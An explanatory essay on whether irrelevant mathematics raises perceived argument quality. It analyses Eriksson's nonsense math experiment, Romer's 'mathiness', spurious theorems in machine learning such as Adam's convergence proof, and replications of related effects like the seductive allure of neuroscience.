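# Irrelevant mathematics and formal notation as boosts to perceived argument quality

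## What counts as irrelevant mathematics in an argument?

Mathematics in a text is irrelevant if deleting it would not remove support for any of the text's claims. It may be an equation whose symbols stand for nothing, or a correct and difficult theorem about something else. In *The nonsense math effect*, the paper that gave the finding its name, Eriksson (2012) reported that people with postgraduate degrees tended to rate research more highly when its abstract ended with an unrelated equation.

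Theorems and formulas also appear in arguments about AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm. Some writers cite coherence theorems as showing that agents who do not maximize expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value to the agent) can be led into choices that are worse by their own preferences. Others cite power-seeking theorems, which state that, under given assumptions, keeping more options open is optimal for most goals. Whether citing these theorems changes how lay readers judge the claims attached to them is a separate question from whether the theorems support those claims. A lay reader here is anyone without the training to check the mathematics in question, so a historian with a doctorate is a lay reader of a theorem in decision theory.

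### Quality, perceived quality and belief

The quality of an argument is how well its reasons support its conclusion, regardless of who is reading. Perceived quality is how good readers judge the argument to be, and belief is whether they accept the conclusion. Any combination of these is possible. A reader may think an argument for a new tax is careful and well made but reject the tax because of other evidence, or may already favour the tax but find the argument weak. Eriksson asked participants to rate the quality of research, not whether they believed its findings, so the nonsense math effect is a result about perceived quality.

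The closest evidence on how far belief follows perceived quality comes from research on persuasive messages. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard et al., 2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error. This leaves more than four fifths of the variation in attitude unaccounted for. The direction of the relationship is also unclear, since people who already agree with a message may rate it as effective for that reason. An equation that raised ratings by several points might therefore change belief by less, or not at all.

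### The deletion test

A piece of mathematics is irrelevant to an argument if removing it would leave every claim as well supported as before. If a claim would lose support, the mathematics is relevant to that claim, which may be much smaller than the one in the title.

In an invented example, a small archive keeps its records on two disks, and a staff member writes a memo asking for a third. Each disk has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the archive loses its records only if every disk fails before the annual check. If the failures are independent, the chance of total loss is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 with two disks, or 1 in 400. With three it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. A third disk therefore makes total loss twenty times less likely. Without the calculation, "twenty times less likely" would be a bare assertion.

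Now suppose the memo's case for a third disk is that disks fail, the records are irreplaceable and a third disk is cheap. A further sentence gives "total archival exposure" as E = ∫ λ(t)ρ(t) dt, but the memo does not explain λ or ρ, and E never appears again. Removing that sentence would leave the case exactly as strong, and it may well be a good case.

Mathematics can be correct and still be irrelevant to an argument. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes translating five statistical arguments into a form that a computer can verify. Some of the resulting bounds passed verification but, in the paper's words, "said almost nothing". In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) argues that as AI systems make correct proofs easy to produce, the scarce thing is a shared understanding of why a result matters. A proof checker can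 confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to work out how the theorem relates to the claim beside it. Lay readers are badly placed to do this. They might notice that E is never used again, but could not tell whether a well-explained theorem bears on the conclusion.

Used properly, mathematics makes the meaning of terms precise and the assumptions explicit, so others can check whether a conclusion follows. It can also give results that verbal reasoning cannot reliably reach, such as how much a third disk helps.

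### Three grades of misuse

Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics into social science, complained of papers that used mathematics to make a point better made with simple logic, treated a model's properties as properties of the world, or included mathematics to look impressive. A slightly different division is more useful for judging arguments because it separates the ways mathematics can fail to support a claim.

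The crudest misuse is a meaningless equation, like the integral in the archive memo. A less crude one is a correct theorem that does not support the main claim. For example, the memo might cite the result that sorting n records by comparing them in pairs takes on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case. The result is true and concerns records, but it has no bearing on how many disks to buy.

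In the remaining grade, a relevant theorem is applied where its assumptions don't hold. If all the disks in the good version of the memo sit on one basement shelf, with a separate 1 percent chance each year of a flood that would destroy them all, their failures are no longer independent. The yearly risk of total loss is then about 1.25 percent with two disks and 1.01 percent with three, so the third disk hardly helps, and the true risk with three is about eighty times what the formula gave. The multiplication is correct, but the bridging premise, the unproved claim that a theorem's assumptions hold of the real system under discussion, is false.

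The deletion test catches meaningless equations and unsupportive theorems, but it misses stretched theorems. In the basement memo, a claim does lose its apparent support when the calculation is removed. The reader must also check whether the assumptions are true of this archive, which requires knowledge of basements as well as probability.

Experiments on the nonsense math effect have tested meaningless equations, whereas disputes about coherence and power-seeking theorems in AI risk are mostly about whether the theorems describe actual AI systems. A reader's being impressed by meaningless equations is at best indirect evidence of how the same reader would respond to a genuine theorem whose application is doubtful.

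### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer gave the name "mathiness" to writing whose formal part makes the informal part seem better supported than it is. Romer wrote that mathiness mixes words and symbols as real theory does but "leaves ample room for slippage" between them. Romer's model of good practice was Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth, where the word "capital" corresponds to a variable in the equations, to figures in the national accounts, and to machines and buildings that anyone can see. Romer contrasted this with a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott that uses "location" as an input to production. Location has no unit of measurement, and the paper asserts without explanation that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asked whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location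 as an extra 5-year-old.

Slippage can occur even where the symbols have a clear meaning. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll built a model in which growth settles at a steady positive rate, given an assumption about the initial state of knowledge that is hard to justify. They proposed an alternative in which knowledge starts out bounded but new knowledge arrives at an arbitrarily low frequency, and they called the two versions observationally equivalent. Romer objected that the answer depends on the order of two limits. If time goes to infinity first, every such economy reaches the steady rate, however rare the arrivals. But people observe growth at a particular date, and at any fixed, sufficiently late date, the growth rate falls toward zero as arrivals become rarer. The two versions would therefore look quite different to an observer.

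Romer did not count an ordinary mistake as mathiness. A proof in a 2009 paper by Lucas needed a certain fraction to be below 1, but a formula on the same page implied that it was above 1. Romer called this an easy oversight to make, but was troubled that no colleague, referee or editor had caught it. If readers cannot easily distinguish mathiness from theory, Romer argued, they will eventually stop taking any paper with symbols in it seriously, and authors will stop doing the work that real theory requires. Romer was a party to the dispute, having built the rival kind of growth model, and took the main examples from the other side. Readers can check the objections about location and the two limits without taking a side.

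Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) brought the term into machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They argued that vague definitions can hide problems in the theory, and that apparent technical depth can prop up weak arguments in the prose. Lipton recalled that, early in graduate school, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. The paper is a critique by insiders that gives examples but doesn't count cases, so it cannot establish how common the practice was.

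Lipton and Steinhardt use the term "spurious theorems" for theorems that lend authority to empirical results without supporting a paper's main claims. Steinhardt admitted to having published an example, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had limited relevance to the learning algorithm but "might confer a sense of theoretical depth to readers". *Learning Fast-Mixing Models for Structured Prediction* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2015), where the discussion appears, concerns procedures that sample from a complicated probability distribution by taking random steps, with occasional restarts from a simple distribution. The staged version passes through several samplers in turn, and a theorem guarantees that the influence of its starting point fades quickly if it restarts often enough. Steinhardt and Liang used a staged sampler in one of their two experiments, so deleting the theorem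 would remove that sampler's guarantee, but it would not change the learning algorithm.

Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known case is Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's parameters step by step during training. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) includes a theorem about the method's regret, which is the gap between its accumulated loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight. The theorem states that average regret shrinks to zero on convex problems, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate dips to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. The case is mild because Kingma and Ba acknowledged that their analysis "does not apply to non-convex problems" and relied on experiments for those.

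The theorem was also wrong. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented in 2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar found the faulty step in the proof and built a simple convex problem on which Adam fails. The method must pick a number between −1 and 1. In every three steps, one pushes it strongly toward −1, the best answer, and two push it weakly toward 1. Adam divides each push by the size of recent ones, which shrinks the strong push until it no longer outweighs the two weak ones, and the method ends up at 1, the worst answer.

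The field therefore ran the deletion test in practice. The claim about average regret lost its support, but the claim that Adam trains neural networks well did not, because it rested on experiments. ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the Adam paper its Test of Time award. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) extended the failure to every fixed setting of Adam's two decay parameters, but still called Adam the most popular method for training neural networks, with nearly 250,000 citations.

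The counterexample can also be overextended if it is read as a warning that Adam is unsafe to use. It does cover the usual settings, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, pointed out that Reddi and colleagues choose the settings first and then construct a problem to defeat them, whereas engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. For problems fixed in advance, Zhang and colleagues proved that suitable settings bring Adam to or near a point where the loss is locally flat. Both theorems are true, and Reddi and colleagues had already noted that avoiding the failure would take settings chosen for the problem.

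Lipton and Steinhardt also complained about loose appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, often summarized as "no learning algorithm is better than any other". Researchers cited it to excuse methods without guarantees, although it does not rule out methods that have them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the result with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any rule for predicting the next bowl from the earlier ones makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that treating them as equally likely amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the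 future, and therefore that learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, likewise argue that the theorem's practical relevance depends on what real learning problems are like.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticized an equation relating intelligence to "optimization power" in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk. They objected that each term combines several meanings, and that the equation implicitly treats each as a quantity measurable on a single scale. Writing the equation does not establish this bridging premise.

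## What did the original experiment do and find?

The nonsense math effect comes from a four-page paper by Kimmo Eriksson about one online experiment. Eriksson is a mathematics professor who came to social science in mid-career and also has a PhD in social psychology, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' page *Kimmo Eriksson*. He wrote that reviewers in pure mathematics typically won't tolerate a sentence whose meaning is obscure, but reviewers in some other fields will. The physicist Alan Sokal had made a similar point in 1996 by publishing a deliberately nonsensical article in the journal *Social Text*. Sokal's targets were scholars hostile to science, whereas Eriksson saw mathematics misused in fields that admire science too uncritically.

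Eriksson acknowledged that these impressions might be biased and that people in technical fields might admire obscure mathematics just as much, and ran the experiment to find out. Eriksson predicted that people from fields such as the humanities and social science would tend to rate research more highly when it included meaningless mathematics, and that people from mathematics, natural science and technology would not.

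### Two abstracts and one added sentence

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He advertised for people with a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research reports, offering $0.50 for about five minutes' work. Of the participants, 88 percent reported a master's degree and 12 percent a PhD. About a third said they had read more than 100 research reports, and 12 percent said they had read fewer than ten.

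The questionnaire explained that conference organizers often have to pick the best research from short abstracts alone. Participants then read two abstracts and rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. They also rated other aspects, such as how important and interesting it was, but the paper doesn't report those ratings.

Both abstracts came from well-cited papers that a non-specialist could follow. A 2002 evolutionary anthropology paper examined whether the Meriam, who fish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait, share food as insurance against bad days. The evidence was mostly against this, since over 80 percent of sharing relationships between households went only one way. A 2003 sociology paper described matched pairs of people applying for real entry-level jobs, and found that a criminal record was a major barrier to employment.

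Eriksson added one sentence to the end of one abstract. It announced "a mathematical model", gave an equation in brackets, and finished "is developed to describe sequential effects". The equation, with subscripts written after underscores, was:

T_PP = T_0 − f·T_0·d_f² − f·T_P·d_f

Eriksson adapted the sentence from a 1984 paper on reaction times, where sequential effects are the influence of one trial on the next. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. A random half of the participants saw the sentence at the end of the food-sharing abstract, and the rest at the end of the incarceration abstract.

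### Why subtract one rating from the other?

Eriksson's main measure was the rating advantage, a participant's rating of the abstract with the equation minus their rating of the other abstract. The subtraction removes differences in how generously participants rate. But one abstract may be better liked regardless of the equation, so Eriksson used two versions of the questionnaire to control for this.

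Suppose that without an equation, people would give the incarceration abstract 70 points and the food-sharing abstract 60, and that adding the sentence with the equation raises either rating by 5. People who see the sentence in the food-sharing abstract give that abstract 65 and the other 70, a rating advantage of −5 for the abstract with the equation. People who see it in the incarceration abstract give that abstract 75 and the other 60, an advantage of +15. If equal numbers of people see each version, the average advantage is 5 points, which is the true effect. The 10-point difference between the abstracts cancels because it lowers the advantage in one version and raises it equally in the other.

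The difference between the abstracts cancels out only if the two versions are equally common. Eriksson gave each version to 100 people but did not balance the versions within each field. In a group of 16, chance might give 11 people the version with the equation on the incarceration abstract and 5 the other. Their average would be (11 × 15 − 5 × 5) / 16 = 8.75. With the split reversed, it would be 1.25, although the true effect is 5 in both cases. A split at least this uneven would happen about one time in five.

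This leak was probably small in the real data. Eriksson found no significant difference in rating advantage between the two versions (p = .18). That test result implies that the versions differed by about 4 points, and that the abstracts themselves differed by about 2 points if the sentence helped both equally. An 11-to-5 split would then shift a group's average by less than 1 point.

Eriksson took the lack of a significant difference to mean that the equation gave about the same advantage on either abstract, but this does not follow. Suppose people would rate the food-sharing abstract 5 points lower than the incarceration abstract without the equation, and the equation adds 10 points to the food-sharing abstract but nothing to the other. The rating advantage is then 5 in both versions, even though the equation works on only one abstract. The average ratings of each abstract with and without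 the equation would help settle this, but the paper reports only the differences. We also can't tell from the differences whether the equation made one abstract look better or made the plain one beside it look worse. The design does give a fair estimate of the average relative advantage across the two abstracts.

### The size of the effect

The first three columns of figures below are Eriksson's, and the last two are calculated from them. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the data. It is roughly the mean plus or minus twice the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. The standardized effect is the mean divided by the standard deviation.

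| Area of degree | Participants | Mean rating advantage | Standard deviation | Approximate 95% interval | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 | −5.9 to 3.3 | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 | 0.19 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 | 2.0 to 11.2 | 0.31 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 5.4 to 22.4 | 0.60 |
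| Total | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 1.8 to 7.6 | 0.22 |

The overall advantage of 4.7 points is unlikely to be chance (p = .004 in Eriksson's main analysis), but it is small compared with the variation between people. If rating advantages followed a bell curve with this mean and spread, about 59 percent of participants would have rated the abstract with the equation higher, compared with 50 percent if the equation had no effect. The standardized effect of 0.22 is not directly comparable with those from experiments that show each person only one text. It is the average advantage divided by the spread of the differences between two ratings, whereas those experiments divide by the spread of the ratings themselves.

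Eriksson also counted how many people in each field gave the abstract with the equation the higher rating, leaving out ties. Significant majorities did in the humanities and social science group and in the "other" group, so a few extreme ratings are unlikely to explain the result. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100, so experience of reading research did not seem to reduce it.

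The "other" group made up less than a sixth of the sample but contributed nearly half of the total rating advantage. Without it, the average advantage is 3.0 points, with an interval from about 0 to 6. The result for humanities and social science, the fields Eriksson had named in the prediction, does not depend on the "other" group. But the overall average of 4.7 points depends on the sample's mix of fields, and would probably have been different with more engineers or fewer teachers.

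The missing results for importance and interest are a weakness, since a researcher who measures several things can choose to report whichever came out best. Such selective reporting is unlikely to explain the overall effect, because the questionnaire described the study as being about judgments of quality, and a p-value of .004 would stay below the usual threshold of .05 even after the standard correction for ten outcomes.

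### Were medics and scientists immune?

The paper's abstract correctly lists medicine among the fields where Eriksson did not find the effect, but this does not show that medics are immune. Only 16 participants had medical degrees. Their interval of −5.5 to 11.5 includes both the 6.6 points of the humanities and social science group and the −1.3 points of the mathematics, science and technology group, so the data cannot show which group medics resemble.

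With only 16 medics and this much variation, their average would have had to exceed about 8.5 points to be statistically significant. Even if medics responded as strongly as people in the humanities and social sciences, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about two times in three. Eriksson would have needed around 110 medics for an average of 3.0 points to be significant.

Drum (2012) made the opposite mistake in *How Technical Sounding Nonsense Can Boost Your Career Prospects*, an article in the magazine *Mother Jones*, which said the added mathematics had significantly raised the ratings given by people with medical degrees. The article also said half the participants read the original abstract and half the altered one, when everyone read one of each. A physics blog at the University of Waikato correctly reported that medics did give higher ratings but were too few for the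 difference to be significant.

There is more evidence about people with degrees in mathematics, science and technology. An average effect as large as the overall 4.7 points looks unlikely for them, but their interval runs up to 3.3, so an effect of 2 or 3 points remains possible. The evidence for a difference between fields is stronger. The rating advantage was 7.9 points larger in the humanities and social science group than in the technical group, with an interval of about 1.4 to 14.4. The data therefore suggest that technically trained participants responded less to this equation, but don't show that they ignored it. Eriksson cautioned that something other than mathematical training might explain the gap, since people choose their own fields.

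### What did the added sentence contribute?

Eriksson compared abstracts with and without an extra sentence. The sentence contained an equation, an unfamiliar technical phrase, and a claim that the researchers had built a model, and it also made the abstract longer. The experiment measured the combined effect of these differences. Separating the effect of length from the rest would have required a filler sentence of the same length without mathematics.

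The length of an explanation can affect how satisfying people find it. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked students and Mechanical Turk workers to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). Some explanations contained irrelevant neuroscience, and the experimenters separately varied length by padding or trimming the text. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, about the same gap as between explanations with neuroscience (0.34) and without it (0.11). The two effects were independent.

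Eriksson's sentence added only nine words and an equation to abstracts of more than 100 words, so length is unlikely to account for the whole effect. Scientists and engineers also read the extra words but gave no higher ratings, which is further evidence against length. The experiment cannot rule out that they liked the length but marked the abstract down for the nonsense. It shows that the sentence raised ratings, but not how much of the rise came from the mathematics.

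A more serious problem is that the sentence makes a claim about the paper. The equation is meaningless in its new setting, but participants could understand the statement that a model "is developed" and had no reason to think it false. A commenter on Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames* pointed out that abstracts in some fields promise an interesting result and leave the explanation to the paper, on the assumption that referees have checked it. Someone who sees only the abstract might reasonably think it would be impressive if the researchers had managed to fit such a model to such an unpromising subject. A reader of Plus' *The nonsense maths effect* (2013) argued similarly that people have to trust experts on matters they can't check, and that a stated model usually means more rigorous work.

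On this view, the higher ratings were a sensible response to false information. The Language Log commenter added that the response was only "just about reasonable", because the sentence was odd enough to arouse suspicion. That seems right for the incarceration abstract, which describes a field experiment with job applicants and has no obvious place for a model of sequential effects. It is less clearly right for the food-sharing abstract, which already mentions a "risk reduction reciprocity (RRR) model", since a non-specialist could easily suppose that reciprocity involves sequences of giving and receiving.

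Eriksson could have tested this by giving some participants the sentence without the equation. If ratings had risen just as much, mentioning a model would have been enough to raise them. The experiment shows that such a sentence can help an abstract when readers see only the abstract, which matters to anyone who selects conference papers this way. It is much weaker evidence about readers who have the complete argument and can see that the equation is irrelevant to it. The experiment did not test why an equation might impress people.

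Eriksson also used only one equation, so even with 200 participants the experiment couldn't test whether the effect varies between equations. This one is short, has several subscripts and looks like something from a scientific paper. A familiar formula or half a page of integrals might have had a larger effect, or none, or put readers off. On Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman drew the suitably limited conclusion that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who don't understand it. Later experiments would need to test whether other equations and other texts produce the same result.

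### Who were the participants?

Eriksson had no independent evidence that participants held the degrees they reported. The advertisement said that a postgraduate degree was required, so anyone without one had a reason to lie. To support using the site, Eriksson cited *Running experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2010), in which Paolacci, Chandler and Ipeirotis rated the risk of dishonest answers there as low. But in *Lie for a Dime* (2016), Chandler and Paolacci reported four studies in which a substantial number of workers misrepresented themselves to qualify for a study.

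In *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) measured how often workers misrepresent themselves to qualify for studies by asking the same people twice. They first surveyed about 1,100 workers when nothing depended on the answers, and later offered them paid studies with entry requirements. One study was only for kayak owners, who were 7 percent of the original group. At least 83 percent of those who completed it had earlier said they did not own a kayak and did not report buying one since. When a study was only for people with a cat or a dog, who were 70 percent of the original group, 24 percent had changed their answer. In four of the five studies, the researchers also repeated the question without making it a condition of entry, and at most 4 percent of answers changed.

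None of these studies asked about degrees, so the rate of false claims in Eriksson's sample is unknown. Half of the Mechanical Turk workers in the study by Weisberg and colleagues reported an advanced degree. If those reports were accurate, having a degree was closer to owning a pet than to owning a kayak in how common it was, and the share of impostors may have been toward the lower end of the range, though probably not zero.

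False degrees do not undermine the overall effect, because chance decided which abstract had the equation for each participant. They do cast doubt on the description of the sample as people with postgraduate degrees, and they make the differences between fields less certain. If people who lied about their degrees picked a field at random, they would have made the groups look more alike than they were. If many of them picked the same category, its average would partly describe people who had never studied the subject. They may also judge things differently. In a study of fiber supplements for people aged 50 and over, Sharpe Wessling and colleagues found that only 8 percent of the younger people who lied about their age declined all the products, compared with 25 percent of those who were old enough.

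Participants may also have read the abstracts carelessly because the pay was low. The fee came to about $6 an hour, which a commenter on Language Log noted was below the minimum wage. But it was generous for Mechanical Turk, where Paolacci and colleagues put the typical worker's acceptable wage at about $1.40 an hour. To catch people who weren't paying attention, they also asked survey respondents whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. About 4 percent of Mechanical Turk workers failed this check, compared with about 6 percent of university students. Eriksson reported no such check. Random ratings would have pulled the average advantage toward zero, but people who skimmed the text and noticed little except the equation could have increased it.

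Few of the participants resembled the people who usually judge research. Only about 24 reported having a PhD, and Eriksson did not give them abstracts from their own fields. An anthropologist refereeing a paper on food sharing would know what a model in that area looks like and could check the model against the rest of the paper.

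## Has the effect been replicated?

No one appears to have published a direct replication of Eriksson's experiment, using the same abstracts and added sentence with new participants. No preregistered repeat or student project is known either, though class exercises and failed attempts often stay unpublished. Eriksson left open how far the effect extends, and suggested that people may be impressed by anything they don't understand, not only mathematics.

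The nonsense math effect has no recorded replication, so the case for it rests on the original data, on experiments with similar materials, and on how often results of this kind hold up. A missing record "is not evidence that the finding failed to replicate", according to the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), which runs an online atlas of replications. FORRT makes this point in its entry for *Learning spurious associations from mathematics textbooks*, an unrelated study that no one has yet repeated.

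### Graphs and a chemical formula

*Blinded with Science* (2014), by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University, contains the experiments that came closest to using an equation. In one, people read that a drug reduced illness, and some also saw a graph of the same information. Of those who saw the graph, 97 percent believed in the drug, compared with 68 percent of the others, according to Outside the Beltway's *Charts are persuasive*. In another, 57 people read about a drug. Some saw its chemical formula, and the rest read it described in words. Those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours on average, compared with 3.8 hours for the others, according to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science* (2014).

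Tal and Wansink's graphs differ greatly from Eriksson's equation. In *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015), Tal and Wansink explained that the graphs added nothing to the text and that most people with an elementary education could presumably understand them. If such graphs persuade people, they don't do it by confusing them.

The chemical formula is much closer to Eriksson's equation. Few consumers can interpret one, and it doesn't show them how long a drug lasts. But it does describe the drug, whereas Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with food sharing or criminal records. Tal and Wansink also measured a belief about a product, not the perceived quality of research. Their comparison was cleaner than Eriksson's in one respect, because the people who didn't see the formula were given the same information in words.

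The weakness of the formula experiment is its small sample. If the 57 people were split evenly, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for psychology, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. When an experiment this small finds a significant effect, its estimate of the effect is usually too high, because a lower estimate would not have reached significance. Mother Jones criticized the tiny sample at the time, along with an error in how the paper described the formula.

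Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, tried to replicate the result for graphs. They suspected that a chart might help people understand how well the drug worked, which would be a sensible reason to find it persuasive. Across four experiments with 623 participants, charts seemed to improve understanding, though probably only a little. But text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less.

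This is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Blinded with science* entry, which records it as failed. All four experiments used charts, so the formula experiment has apparently never been repeated. The failure with charts is a reason to trust the formula result less, because the original chart and formula results came from the same paper, but it did not test the formula result itself.

Wansink's other work is a further reason for caution. By March 2018, journals had retracted several of his papers for problems such as duplicated material and unreliable data, and had corrected more, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some* (2018). Later that year, Cornell found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct. *Blinded with Science* had not been retracted when Discover wrote about it. Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run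 and analysed the study himself to test a specific hypothesis, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of its datasets and got the same results. A reanalysis can catch calculation errors but can't show that new participants would respond the same way.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

The evidence is much better for a related effect, in which irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. Deena Weisberg and others first reported it in 2008, and Eriksson cited their study as a parallel. One of their examples is the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know the fact, while the bad one just restated the finding as people making more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read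 that brain scans linked the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which explains nothing further. Novices and students rated bad explanations more highly when they included neuroscience, but experts did not.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. They preregistered the study and used all 18 of the original findings. They also put the irrelevant neuroscience in its own sentence, so that the rest of the explanation read the same with or without it. This made their materials more like Eriksson's, though a sentence about the frontal lobe looks more relevant to an explanation of behaviour than an equation for sequential effects does to a study of job applicants.

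Less expert readers again gave explanations higher ratings when they included neuroscience. In the paper's statistical model, the added sentence multiplied the estimated odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 for people without a high school diploma. The benefit disappeared at a level of expertise slightly above a degree in natural science. For people with a postdoctoral or higher position in neuroscience, the sentence multiplied the odds by about 0.6, so it tended to lower their ratings. The figures for the two ends are rough because the model assumes that the effect changes steadily from one level of expertise to the next.

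Väth and colleagues called the differences between good and bad explanations "surprisingly small". On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. For a participant of average expertise, adding irrelevant neuroscience helped an explanation about half as much, on the model's scale, as replacing a restatement with a real reason. A modest bias can therefore matter a good deal when an explanation's quality has only a weak effect on how readers rate it.

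Their classroom experiment had a different result. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. A researcher who had tested only this example would have concluded that neuroscience makes explanations less appealing. Online participants with a similar level of education also preferred the good explanation of the curse of knowledge without neuroscience, so the example itself is probably part of the reason for the different result. Eriksson's single equation could have been just as unrepresentative.

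There is evidence for the effect of neuroscience text beyond these two studies. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people could compare material with and without neuroscience, and when they rated their satisfaction instead of how convincing the material was. Participants in Eriksson's experiment also made a comparison and judged quality. If mathematics works the same way, an equation would have less effect on a reader who sees only one paper and has to decide whether to believe it.

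The effects of other kinds of irrelevant science have replicated less well. A 2008 study by David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that pictures of brains made scientific reasoning look better, but two reviews and several other studies failed to replicate this, according to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*. A student project also failed to replicate the finding that people prefer explanations with irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology (p = .376, according to FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* entry). But the project may have been too insensitive to detect much, because it also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = .062), a difference that had been particularly strong in the original study.

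So far, the effects of irrelevant text have replicated better than those of irrelevant pictures. Eriksson used a sentence containing an equation, and it is hard to know whether readers treat an equation more like words or like a picture.

### "Predicts" instead of "causes"

*Hedges, mottes, and baileys* (Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment similar to Eriksson's but without added mathematics. Its 142 participants, mostly academic psychologists, read abstracts of two invented, non-experimental studies. One study linked scientific reasoning in kindergarten to going to college, and the other linked third-grade reading to later test scores. For each participant, one abstract, chosen at random, said the early skill "causes" the later result, and the other said it "predicts" it. Both abstracts ended by recommending more teaching of the early skill, which makes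 sense only if the skill has a causal effect.

On a five-point scale, ratings of the design and analysis averaged 3.24 with "predicts" and 2.80 with "causes". The difference was about half a standard deviation in the full sample, and ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 standard deviations across the paper's four analyses. The paper's summary gives the lower figure as 0.34, which appears to be the difference in scale points. The largest estimate came from the 55 people who met the preregistered criteria. Most of the others were excluded for misreporting how many of the abstracts used causal language, often because they thought both did. The effect appeared with or without these exclusions, but its size depended on them.

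This shows that a few words can change how experts judge a study they know only from its abstract. It is weak evidence about irrelevant equations, because the words that changed were relevant. A correlational study cannot easily support the word "causes", so a psychologist has a good reason to mark it down for using that word. The gap may be a penalty for overclaiming instead of a bonus for technical language. By contrast, readers who understood Eriksson's equation had no reason to raise their rating.

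Two of the findings bear on Eriksson's experiment. The first concerns its design, in which people rated two abstracts in a row and may have exaggerated the difference between them. Readers can't check for this from Eriksson's paper. When Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues reanalyzed their own data using only the first abstract each person read, the effect was about the same size (0.59 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 using both), so comparison did not create the effect in their experiment.

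Participants also rated how strongly each study supported its final recommendation. On this measure, the advantage of "predicts" was only 0.16 to 0.27 standard deviations, and it was clearly significant in only one of the four analyses. The wording raised the perceived quality of the study more than the perceived support for its recommendation, and the same may be true of an irrelevant equation.

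### What are the odds for a single study?

Without a direct replication, the best guide is how often similar findings hold up. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals from 2009 to 2018. They successfully replicated 151 claims, or 55 percent, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The success rate was 49 percent when they weighted each paper equally, and also 49 percent for psychology. In about one paper in ten, the new result was significant but had the opposite pattern.

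The effects also shrank. Tyner and colleagues measured them as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications, or from about 6 percent of the variation in an outcome to about 1 percent. Small sample size probably doesn't explain the drop, since the typical replication had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project selected only positive results, and luck helps make results positive.

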